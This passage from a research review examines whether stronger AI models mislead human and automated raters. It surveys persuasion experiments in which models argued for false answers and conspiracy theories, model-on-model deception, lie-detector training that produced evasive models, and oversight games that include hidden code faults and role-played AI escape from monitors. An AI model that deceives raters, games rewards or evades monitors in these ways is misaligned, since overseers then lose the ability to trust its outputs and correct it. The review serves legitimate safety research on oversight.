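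Limiting the AI to roughly human message length and speed had a much larger effect. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the limits, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the 13 groups of persuaders and models in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

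The people being persuaded could barely tell when claims were inaccurate. Their suspicion that a partner had lied or made things up hardly correlated with the share of claims that were false (0.05), and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This is a problem for preference ratings, because a long answer full of specific claims gives raters more to check and apparently impresses them more.

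The last experiment tested behaviour instead of opinion. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders on opinions, or of either the AI or the humans on donations. But this fading does little to protect preference data, because raters usually judge responses immediately.

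This study compares models with people, not weaker models with stronger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier AI systems were on average no more persuasive than humans, which suggests that models have become more persuasive, but the studies used different tasks and people. The models also did not argue for known falsehoods.

### Persuading people of true and false answers

Quiz questions let researchers compare persuasion toward right answers with persuasion toward wrong ones. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered 888 people money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the promoted answer. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. A follow-up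 used DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions.

| Persuader | Correct answers with no persuader | After arguments for the right answer | After arguments for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude was better than people at both misleading quiz takers and helping them. It seems to have done more harm than good, but quiz takers were already right 70% of the time, so they had more room to get worse than to improve. When the effects are measured in odds, which allow for this, Claude's truthful arguments roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, from 2.4 to 4.7, and its deceptive ones roughly halved them, to 1.2. DeepSeek's deceptive arguments had a larger effect than its truthful ones, dividing the odds by 2.2 where the truthful ones multiplied them by 1.7.

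Quiz takers also became less willing to follow Claude towards wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their willingness to follow it towards right ones did not clearly change. People who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments were less likely to follow its later advice, but rejecting a human's false argument had no such effect. Raters may therefore get better at resisting a particular model. The quiz probably made this easier than ordinary rating would, because about half of the arguments were for wrong answers and participants knew that the advice might be unhelpful.

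In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with conspiracy theories. They asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions.

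The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while arguments in favour moved 7% that far. After a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

An older experiment seems to show that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Some also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. For headlines, deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones.

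This comparison has the same problem as the raw quiz scores, because someone who already believes a true headline can change their belief more when a model denies it than when a model confirms it. The researchers also had not planned the comparison in advance, and they had selected the best explanations. One of their printed trivia examples has the facts backwards, treating as deceptive the correct explanation that a plane's black box is bright orange.

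There is better evidence that explanations added to the effect of false verdicts. A false verdict alone made people believe false headlines more, and a deceptive explanation increased belief by a further 0.3 points. Explanations that did not logically support their conclusion were less effective. This is one way capability could matter, since a stronger model should make fewer obvious errors of logic. But Danry and colleagues used only one model, so they could not test this.

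### Models misleading other models

*An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One model argued that a wrong answer to an exam question was right, or that a right answer was wrong. Another model, not a human, then judged the answer.

All four models misled the others. GPT-3.5 normally judged nearly 70% of answers correctly, but only about 20% after reading a misleading explanation, well below the 50% it would have got by guessing. Stronger judges were only slightly harder to mislead. The smallest Llama model often accepted a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, while GPT-3.5 was harder to persuade without an argument.

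GPT-3.5, the most capable of the four models, was the least successful at misleading others. This was partly because it failed to argue for the wrong verdict in 15.8% of the cases the researchers checked, compared with about 5% for the Llama models. Leaving those cases out made the relationship between capability and success at misleading much weaker. It is hard to conclude more from only four models. The researchers told models defending a wrong answer that the answer had already been proven correct, so the models' explanations are not good evidence of deception in the strict sense.

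These models are very old. More recent work still finds that weak automated judges can miss simple mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) includes an example of a weak judge accepting a fluent answer that gave 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550.

### From changing minds to winning ratings

Participants in these experiments heard only one side, whereas a rater who compares two answers sees the case for each. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. If greater capability raises the scores of the honest and misleading answers by the same amount, that probability doesn't change.

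The quiz results suggest that a large persuasive effect need not become a large bias when people compare answers. If a quiz taker read Claude's arguments for both answers and their effects on the odds simply combined, the effects would almost cancel out. The quiz taker would choose correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 70% without any arguments. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives about 70%, compared with 75%. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and real readers may not combine arguments this way. Sharma and colleagues' raters, who did see both sides, usually preferred the correction to the skilful falsehood.

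Ratings of single answers offer less protection against rewarding a misleading model. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants who spoke to the misleading model rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5 on average, while those who spoke to the truthful model rated its arguments 3.8. Participants also rated the misleading model as more collaborative and informative. Costello and colleagues suggest that this was partly because participants had chosen theories they found somewhat credible, so the truthful model had to challenge them. A product that collects thumbs-up ratings could easily reward the misleading model in this situation.

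Even in a direct comparison, more persuasive writing helps both answers equally only if the honest one contains claims that can be argued for. An admission of uncertainty contains few, so a stronger model could make a competing guess more detailed and persuasive without making the admission more attractive. Greater persuasive ability is therefore most worrying on questions that neither the model nor the rater can answer.

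### From ability to tendency

In these experiments, the researchers told the models which side to take. A model that can promote a conspiracy theory when instructed to may never do so otherwise. Costello and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-4o, almost always refused to promote one.

Simple instructions can also make a model less able to convince people of falsehoods. When Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its effect against them fell only from 12.9 to 11.0, a drop that could be due to chance. The model was evidently able to leave out many of its false claims, and its arguments for the truth were almost as persuasive without them.

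This is compatible with the finding that fabrication did not help models persuade people about politics, because most political questions have true facts to cite on both sides, whereas nearly all the conspiracy theories were false. A model arguing for a false conclusion depends more heavily on false evidence. Requiring accuracy should therefore help most where the conclusion is false, provided the model can recognise which of its claims are true.

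The persuasion reward model comes closest to showing how training could make a model that is able to mislead people more likely to do so. Selecting replies that change minds made the Llama models slightly less accurate, although inaccuracy was not a goal. However, the models had already been told to persuade, and the score measured changes in belief rather than approval. Learning from successful persuasion also does not always make a model less truthful. When the researchers trained the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and the models did not become detectably more persuasive.

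### How many wrong answers raters accept

A direct test would show raters wrong answers from models of different strengths, none of them instructed to persuade, and compare how often raters accept those answers as correct. A search found no such study.

The work of Zhou and colleagues comes closest to addressing this question. They found that people often missed models' errors on difficult questions, and that even among easy questions there was no range in which either the models made no mistakes or people could reliably catch them. This shows that people miss errors, but it does not establish that a model people trust on difficult questions is more convincing than a weaker model answering the same ones. Wen and colleagues compared false-positive rates on the same questions, but before and after training rather than between weaker and stronger models.

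On a fixed set of questions, the harm from better persuasion is limited because raters cannot accept more than all of a model's wrong answers. In one of Wen and colleagues' settings, raters accepted 47% of wrong answers before training. If they accepted the same share of a weak model's wrong answers, a stronger model that gave fewer than 47% as many wrong answers would mislead them less often, even if they believed every one. The limit does not apply when people start asking the stronger model harder questions, where it may be wrong more often and they may be less able to notice.

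## Whether better judging can keep pace

Stronger models won't necessarily mislead raters more often if judging improves too. Developers can help raters notice more flaws, or make the reward depend less on what raters notice. A remedy that works on one model may fail on its successor, so the most useful experiments test several model sizes.

### Critiques written by models

A rater with a few minutes to check a summary may do better with a list of its possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's models to write such lists by imitating example critiques. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including ordinary mistakes by models or human writers and flaws that people had planted to mislead.

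Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. Their answers were harder to criticise, but on most tasks they still found fault with their own work better than smaller models did with theirs. In this experiment, the ability to critique answers therefore kept pace with the ability to write them, at least among the models of 2022. However, even the large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they did not put into their critiques. A model may therefore recognise a bad answer but be unable to show the rater what is wrong with it.

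In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critic models with RLHF to point out problems in code. On code with naturally occurring model errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The critic models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code.

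The 63% figure itself comes from preference judgements, and a critic trained on human approval could learn to write comments that seem more insightful than they are. The critics sometimes invented bugs. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

Flaws that a critic invents can offset the benefit of the real ones it finds. In the earlier example with *q* and *s*, suppose critiques raise *q* from 0.25 to 0.5, so that honest answers win 60% of comparisons instead of 40%. If the critic also convinces raters of an imaginary flaw in 20% of honest answers, and raters go by appearances when both answers or neither seem flawed, honest answers win 50%. A stronger critic would probably invent fewer flaws, but raters might find the ones it did invent harder to dismiss.

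### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and attack each other's case over several rounds, and then the rater, or judge, chooses between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues, whose debate data Wen and colleagues reused, found that judges reached more truthful answers when the debaters were more persuasive. Experiments in which a single persuasive model talks people into wrong answers would lead one to fear the opposite.

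Researchers usually assign the sides in a debate, but an ordinary chatbot picks its own answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) therefore included debates in which the main debater chose which answer to defend. It compared these debates with "consultancy", in which one model argues for its chosen answer unopposed.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, cite both studies as evidence that hearing from a stronger model can make a judge more accurate. They then measured how success depends on the strength of each side. They studied four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent, with language models in every role. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, based on the formula used in chess:

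P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, which they used as a rough measure of general capability. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed against an opponent scoring 400 points higher than the overseer on Chatbot Arena. With a gap that large, voters would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven.

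| Game | What happens as models become more capable | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which villagers look for a hidden killer | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Finding a fault deliberately hidden in a program | Those hiding faults improve much faster than reviewers | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape by an AI system | Monitors improve, escaping systems hardly at all | 9.4% |

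Debaters' ratings stayed flat because a stronger debater argues better for either side, so the gains largely cancel out. If the same held for human judges, whose abilities do not grow with each new model, debates would not become harder to judge as models improved. But a flat trend is reassuring only if judges do well to begin with, and the 51.7% for debate is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. In debate, judges improved with capability on three question sets but hardly at all on a fourth.

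The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps. A developer could have a weak model vet a slightly stronger one, which would then vet the next, instead of having the weak model oversee a much stronger one directly. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of four steps, each with a 90% chance of success, would succeed only 66% of the time.

In the programming game, stronger models were more likely to produce a hidden fault that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to get past the reviewing model. These faults were fairly simple, and a person would often have spotted them. The researchers had told the models to work against the overseer, so the results do not show what models trained on preferences would do.

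Debate relies on truth being easier to argue for than falsehood. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were equally persuasive arguing for the truth or for a falsehood when people began with little confidence in their answer. Arguments for a falsehood did relatively worse only when the person was already confident of the truth. Truth therefore had no advantage when people were unsure, which is probably when raters need the most help. In one experiment, truth also had a smaller advantage when models did the persuading than when people did, so the advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive. But these were conversations with no opponent to expose the false arguments, as there would be in a debate.

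### Rating an answer after its consequences

A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice can make that prediction too optimistic. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a second shopping assistant on ratings given after the outcome. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), uses a language model to simulate what the customer does and what follows, such as whether the television they bought has an 8K screen. The evaluator, also a language model in these experiments, sees this outcome before choosing the better service.

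Even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to exaggerate if it is independent of what the assistant told the customer, because describing a product more favourably then cannot improve the simulated outcome. It could still reward bad advice for other reasons.

The researchers scored how much each buyer in their human study benefited. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1. Buyers who used the assistant trained on immediate satisfaction averaged −0.16, slightly worse than buying nothing, and their regret rate was 64%. Buyers who used the assistant trained on simulated outcomes averaged 0.43, with a regret rate of 23%. Their ratings of that assistant barely changed when they learned the outcome,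 from 3.69 to 3.71 out of 5.

When the assistant was more truthful, people's immediate ratings were also a better guide to how much the buyer benefited. Higher ratings at the end of the conversation went with greater benefit to the buyer for the assistant trained on simulated outcomes, but there was no significant relationship for the one trained on immediate satisfaction. Training on a measure can therefore make it less informative, even if the raters are as careful as before.

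Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. After training only on shopping, the second assistant averaged 0.50 on a set of hallucination tests, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the assistant trained on immediate satisfaction. Its sycophancy was only slightly lower than the original model's, at 66.7% compared with 68.5%.

Outcomes can be hard to observe or simulate. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not later mark down an assistant that had wrongly put them off a good product. Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes using a complete list of each product's features, but no such list exists for advice about a career or a quarrel. They accept that long chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. Their main experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so they do not show whether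 the benefit grows or shrinks with model size.

### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the raters' verdicts alone and correcting the reward. When a user holds a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ (lambda) from the reward of any answer that endorses it. The smallest penalty that prevents training from making such answers more common is

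λ = ln(M / H) / β

Here M is the average of exp(β × reward) among answers that endorse the false belief, and H is the average among answers that do not. If M is no larger than H, the penalty is zero because training would not increase agreement. In the worked example with β = 5, where misleading answers lead by 0.41 points, the penalty is also 0.41. With this penalty, a model that would have gone from misleading 20% of the time to 65% stays at 20%.

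Many policies would meet this condition, including one that learns nothing from training. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalty produces the policy closest to the ordinary trained model. The penalty changes the balance between answers that endorse the user and answers that correct them, but leaves the relative odds of answers within each group as training would have set them. The model should therefore keep most of what it learned from raters about clarity or usefulness.

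Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also describe a single penalty for all prompts. It keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They tested neither version in training. They cite *Linear probe penalties reduce LLM sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward in best-of-N selection.

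The developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement, including agreement conveyed through framing or emphasis. Shapira and colleagues warn that training could exploit errors in any such detector. The developer would also need to know which users are wrong, because penalising agreement on every prompt would also punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. For simple questions, a list of facts may be enough to tell. On the difficult questions where raters are most likely to miss an error, the developer may not know the answer either.

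The penalty also preserves any sycophancy the model had before preference training. A stronger starting model that endorses fewer false beliefs would keep that lower rate, but the penalty would not have caused the improvement.

### Sending suspicious answers to a better rater

Careful checking is often too expensive to apply to every answer. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to choose which answers to check. The detector was a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity for a small set of answers already labelled truthful or deceptive. A cheap labeller would judge most answers, and a more reliable, expensive one would judge those the detector flagged.

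They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples in which the model's instructions contain facts it might have an incentive to conceal. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The example includes one answer that admits the incident and another that denies it. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts information earlier in the conversation.

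Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers for these pairs. They scored truthful answers 1, undetected lies 2 and detected lies −1, and turned the scores into choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. The simulated labellers therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for detected lies, but their scores give 12%.) The preference for undetected lies is a pessimistic assumption about the cheap labellers, since Sharma and colleagues' raters usually preferred the truth even when the false answer was well written.

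If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a lie wins its comparison with probability

73% − 61% × *t*

Truthful answers therefore win most comparisons once the detector catches more than about 38% of lies. At 60% detection, for example, a lie would win only about 36% of comparisons. But when Cundy and Gleave used reinforcement learning with a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained models deceived more than 85% of the time. The lies that the detector missed scored highest, so reinforcement learning favoured them even when lies lost most comparisons overall.

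Direct preference optimisation, in which the model generates no new answers during training, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Reinforcement learning produced almost no deception when the detector caught about 70% of lies and the penalty for moving away from the starting model was large enough. Cundy and Gleave found no clear effect of size among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

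Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, extended the test to five Llama models (1 to 405 billion parameters) and six Qwen models (0.6 to 32 billion). They trained models of every size on the same data and kept each at about the same distance from its starting point. This is close to the controlled comparison that most studies of capability have lacked, but the raters were again simulated.

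With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The downward trend in Llama models was robust when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. With weaker detectors, it was only marginally significant and depended on a single training run of the largest model. In Qwen models, deception clearly fell with size when the detector caught 90% or 99% of lies, but showed no significant trend when it caught 70% or fewer.

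Increasing model size had two opposing effects. At detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models learned the cheap labellers' preference for undetected lies more accurately, which should make the trained models less honest. But larger models were also less deceptive before reinforcement learning, and the limit on how much training could change them helped keep them that way. The two effects were similar in strength in most of the team's experiments, so the favourable trend might disappear if developers allowed training to change models much more.

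### False alarms on unfamiliar data

A detector that flags many truthful answers sends too much work to the expensive labeller. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained and used their detectors on the same kind of data and set them to catch 90% of lies, the detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers from models with more than 1 billion parameters.

The detectors flagged truthful answers much more often on unfamiliar data. The team trained some detectors on MASK, the benchmark of lying under pressure, and then applied them to the original dataset. When set to catch 90% of lies, these detectors flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models. The team also trained detectors on answers prepared by other models and applied them to the model's own answers. At high detection rates, these detectors flagged more than half of the truthful answers from an 8-billion-parameter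 model.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 answers are lies and the detector catches 45 of them. If it wrongly flags 3% of truthful answers, the careful labeller has about 74 answers to check, and most are lies. If it wrongly flags 30%, the labeller has about 330 to check, and only about one in seven is a lie. If lies were rarer, they would make up a smaller share of the flagged answers.

The team also tried removing the careful labeller and giving every flagged answer a low reward. Undetected deception remained at roughly 10–20% when the detector caught at least 90% of lies, with no statistically significant increase over the full procedure. This was true even with detectors that wrongly flagged many truthful answers. But the researchers did not measure how the training affected the models' other abilities, so they could have missed harm from penalising so many good answers.

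Every comparison in these experiments paired a truthful answer with a lie, whereas many pairs in ordinary preference data contain no deceptive answer. The lies also contradicted information the model had been given. A detector trained on such cases may not recognise a mistake that leaves no sign inside the model, and Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on misleading programs. This method is therefore better suited to deception in the strict sense than to misleading answers in general.

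### Tests and rubrics

Developers can do without human judgements when a computer can check the answer, as with many problems in mathematics and programming. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, rewarding correctness gave much better results than an imperfect reward. But a model can pass an incomplete check without solving the problem, as their two-test reward shows.

For questions without a single correct answer, developers increasingly judge answers with rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Once an expert has written the list, no person needs to read each answer. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics for medical questions penalise answers that contain false claims.

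They first tested three grading models with three kinds of rubric on 490 pairs of correct and false answers. They measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 50%. Under a general rubric, stronger graders considerably outperformed weaker ones. The difference narrowed under detailed rubrics, which contained facts that a weak grader might not know. On the hardest pairs, one set of detailed rubrics reached 79%. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the score fell to 66%, and ties rose from 3.6% of pairs to 39%. Even the 79% was favourable, because the model that wrote these rubrics had information about the correct answers.

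The team then put single errors into otherwise unchanged answers to questions from three medical benchmarks. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. But rubric scores often stayed the same. In one illustration, a grader gave indistinguishable scores to an answer with a safe dose and one that recommended a hundred times that dose.

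Rubrics were least effective against errors that their writers could not have anticipated. A rubric may check whether an answer recommends the right drug without checking whether it also adds an unsupported second diagnosis. Adding criteria for known types of error and looking up the facts both helped, but both methods also flagged some of the original answers. Rubric scores can also serve as rewards in training, where a model is not penalised for an error that the rubric does not cover. Writing rubrics more carefully can close some of these gaps, but a stronger model may give longer and less predictable answers that are harder to cover in advance.

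### Models as judges

A language model can also judge an answer directly. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 such judges on the work of research agents, models that search for information over many steps and write a report. The researchers copied existing pieces of work and planted one flaw in each copy, in the reasoning, the use of tools or the final report. People checked that the flaw was present in the copy and absent from the original. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the copy.

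| Judge | Flaw in reasoning | Flaw in tool use | Flaw in report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 3.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.1% | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |

No judge scored above 54.5% on any of the three kinds of flaw. A 50% guessing rate is the wrong baseline for these scores, because ties counted as failures, so a judge that always gave equal scores would get 0%. A low score means that the judge often failed to mark the flawed version down, not necessarily that it preferred that version. In training, a missed flaw would at minimum go unpenalised.

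Stronger judges did not consistently do better. The largest Qwen model did much better than the smallest one shown, but GPT-5-mini found more flaws in reports than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-OSS-120B, a freely available model, did best on reasoning. Judges did better when they assessed individual steps or passages instead of giving one verdict on the whole response. A developer can therefore improve automated judging without a stronger judge, although judging every step costs more.

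### Training models to confess

Another approach is to ask the model what it did wrong. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a separate account of whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded this confession only for honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that had taken a shortcut to earn a high score lost no reward by admitting it.

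The researchers tested the model on situations involving invented facts, ignored instructions, scheming and exploitation of flawed rewards. When its original answer was dishonest or left out its shortcomings, the model often confessed, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest. The method assumes that the easiest way to earn the confession reward is to report misbehaviour rather than cover it up. This assumption is most plausible for serious misbehaviour, because a convincing cover story is hard to construct.

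Confession does not remove the incentive to give a misleading answer, because the answer earns the same reward whether the model confesses or not. It helps only if a developer or user acts on it, such as by discarding the answer or checking it more carefully. A model also cannot confess to a mistake it has not recognised. If stronger models recognise more of their own mistakes, confessions could become more useful, but an experiment on one model cannot establish a trend.

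### How far developers still rely on human preference

Human preference now accounts for a smaller part of training than it did when OpenAI built InstructGPT. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute this to the success of reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can verify. Rubrics have taken over some of the remaining work, and so has AI feedback, which Anthropic was already using for Claude 2.

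However, developers were still using people's reactions in 2025, as the GPT-4o update and Meta's test of heart reactions showed. Tone, personal advice and open-ended writing have no simple test of correctness, so people's opinions are likely to remain important there. Users also tend to reward supportive answers in these areas, and the harm from a misleading answer may take time to appear.

Replacing a human rater with a model does not necessarily remove the rater's influence. OpenAI's critics learned from human feedback, and many chatbots used as judges have been through preference training. Model judges can also add their own biases, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with sycophancy. Leading developers rarely publish how much each kind of reward contributes to a finished model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its behaviour still depends on human preference.
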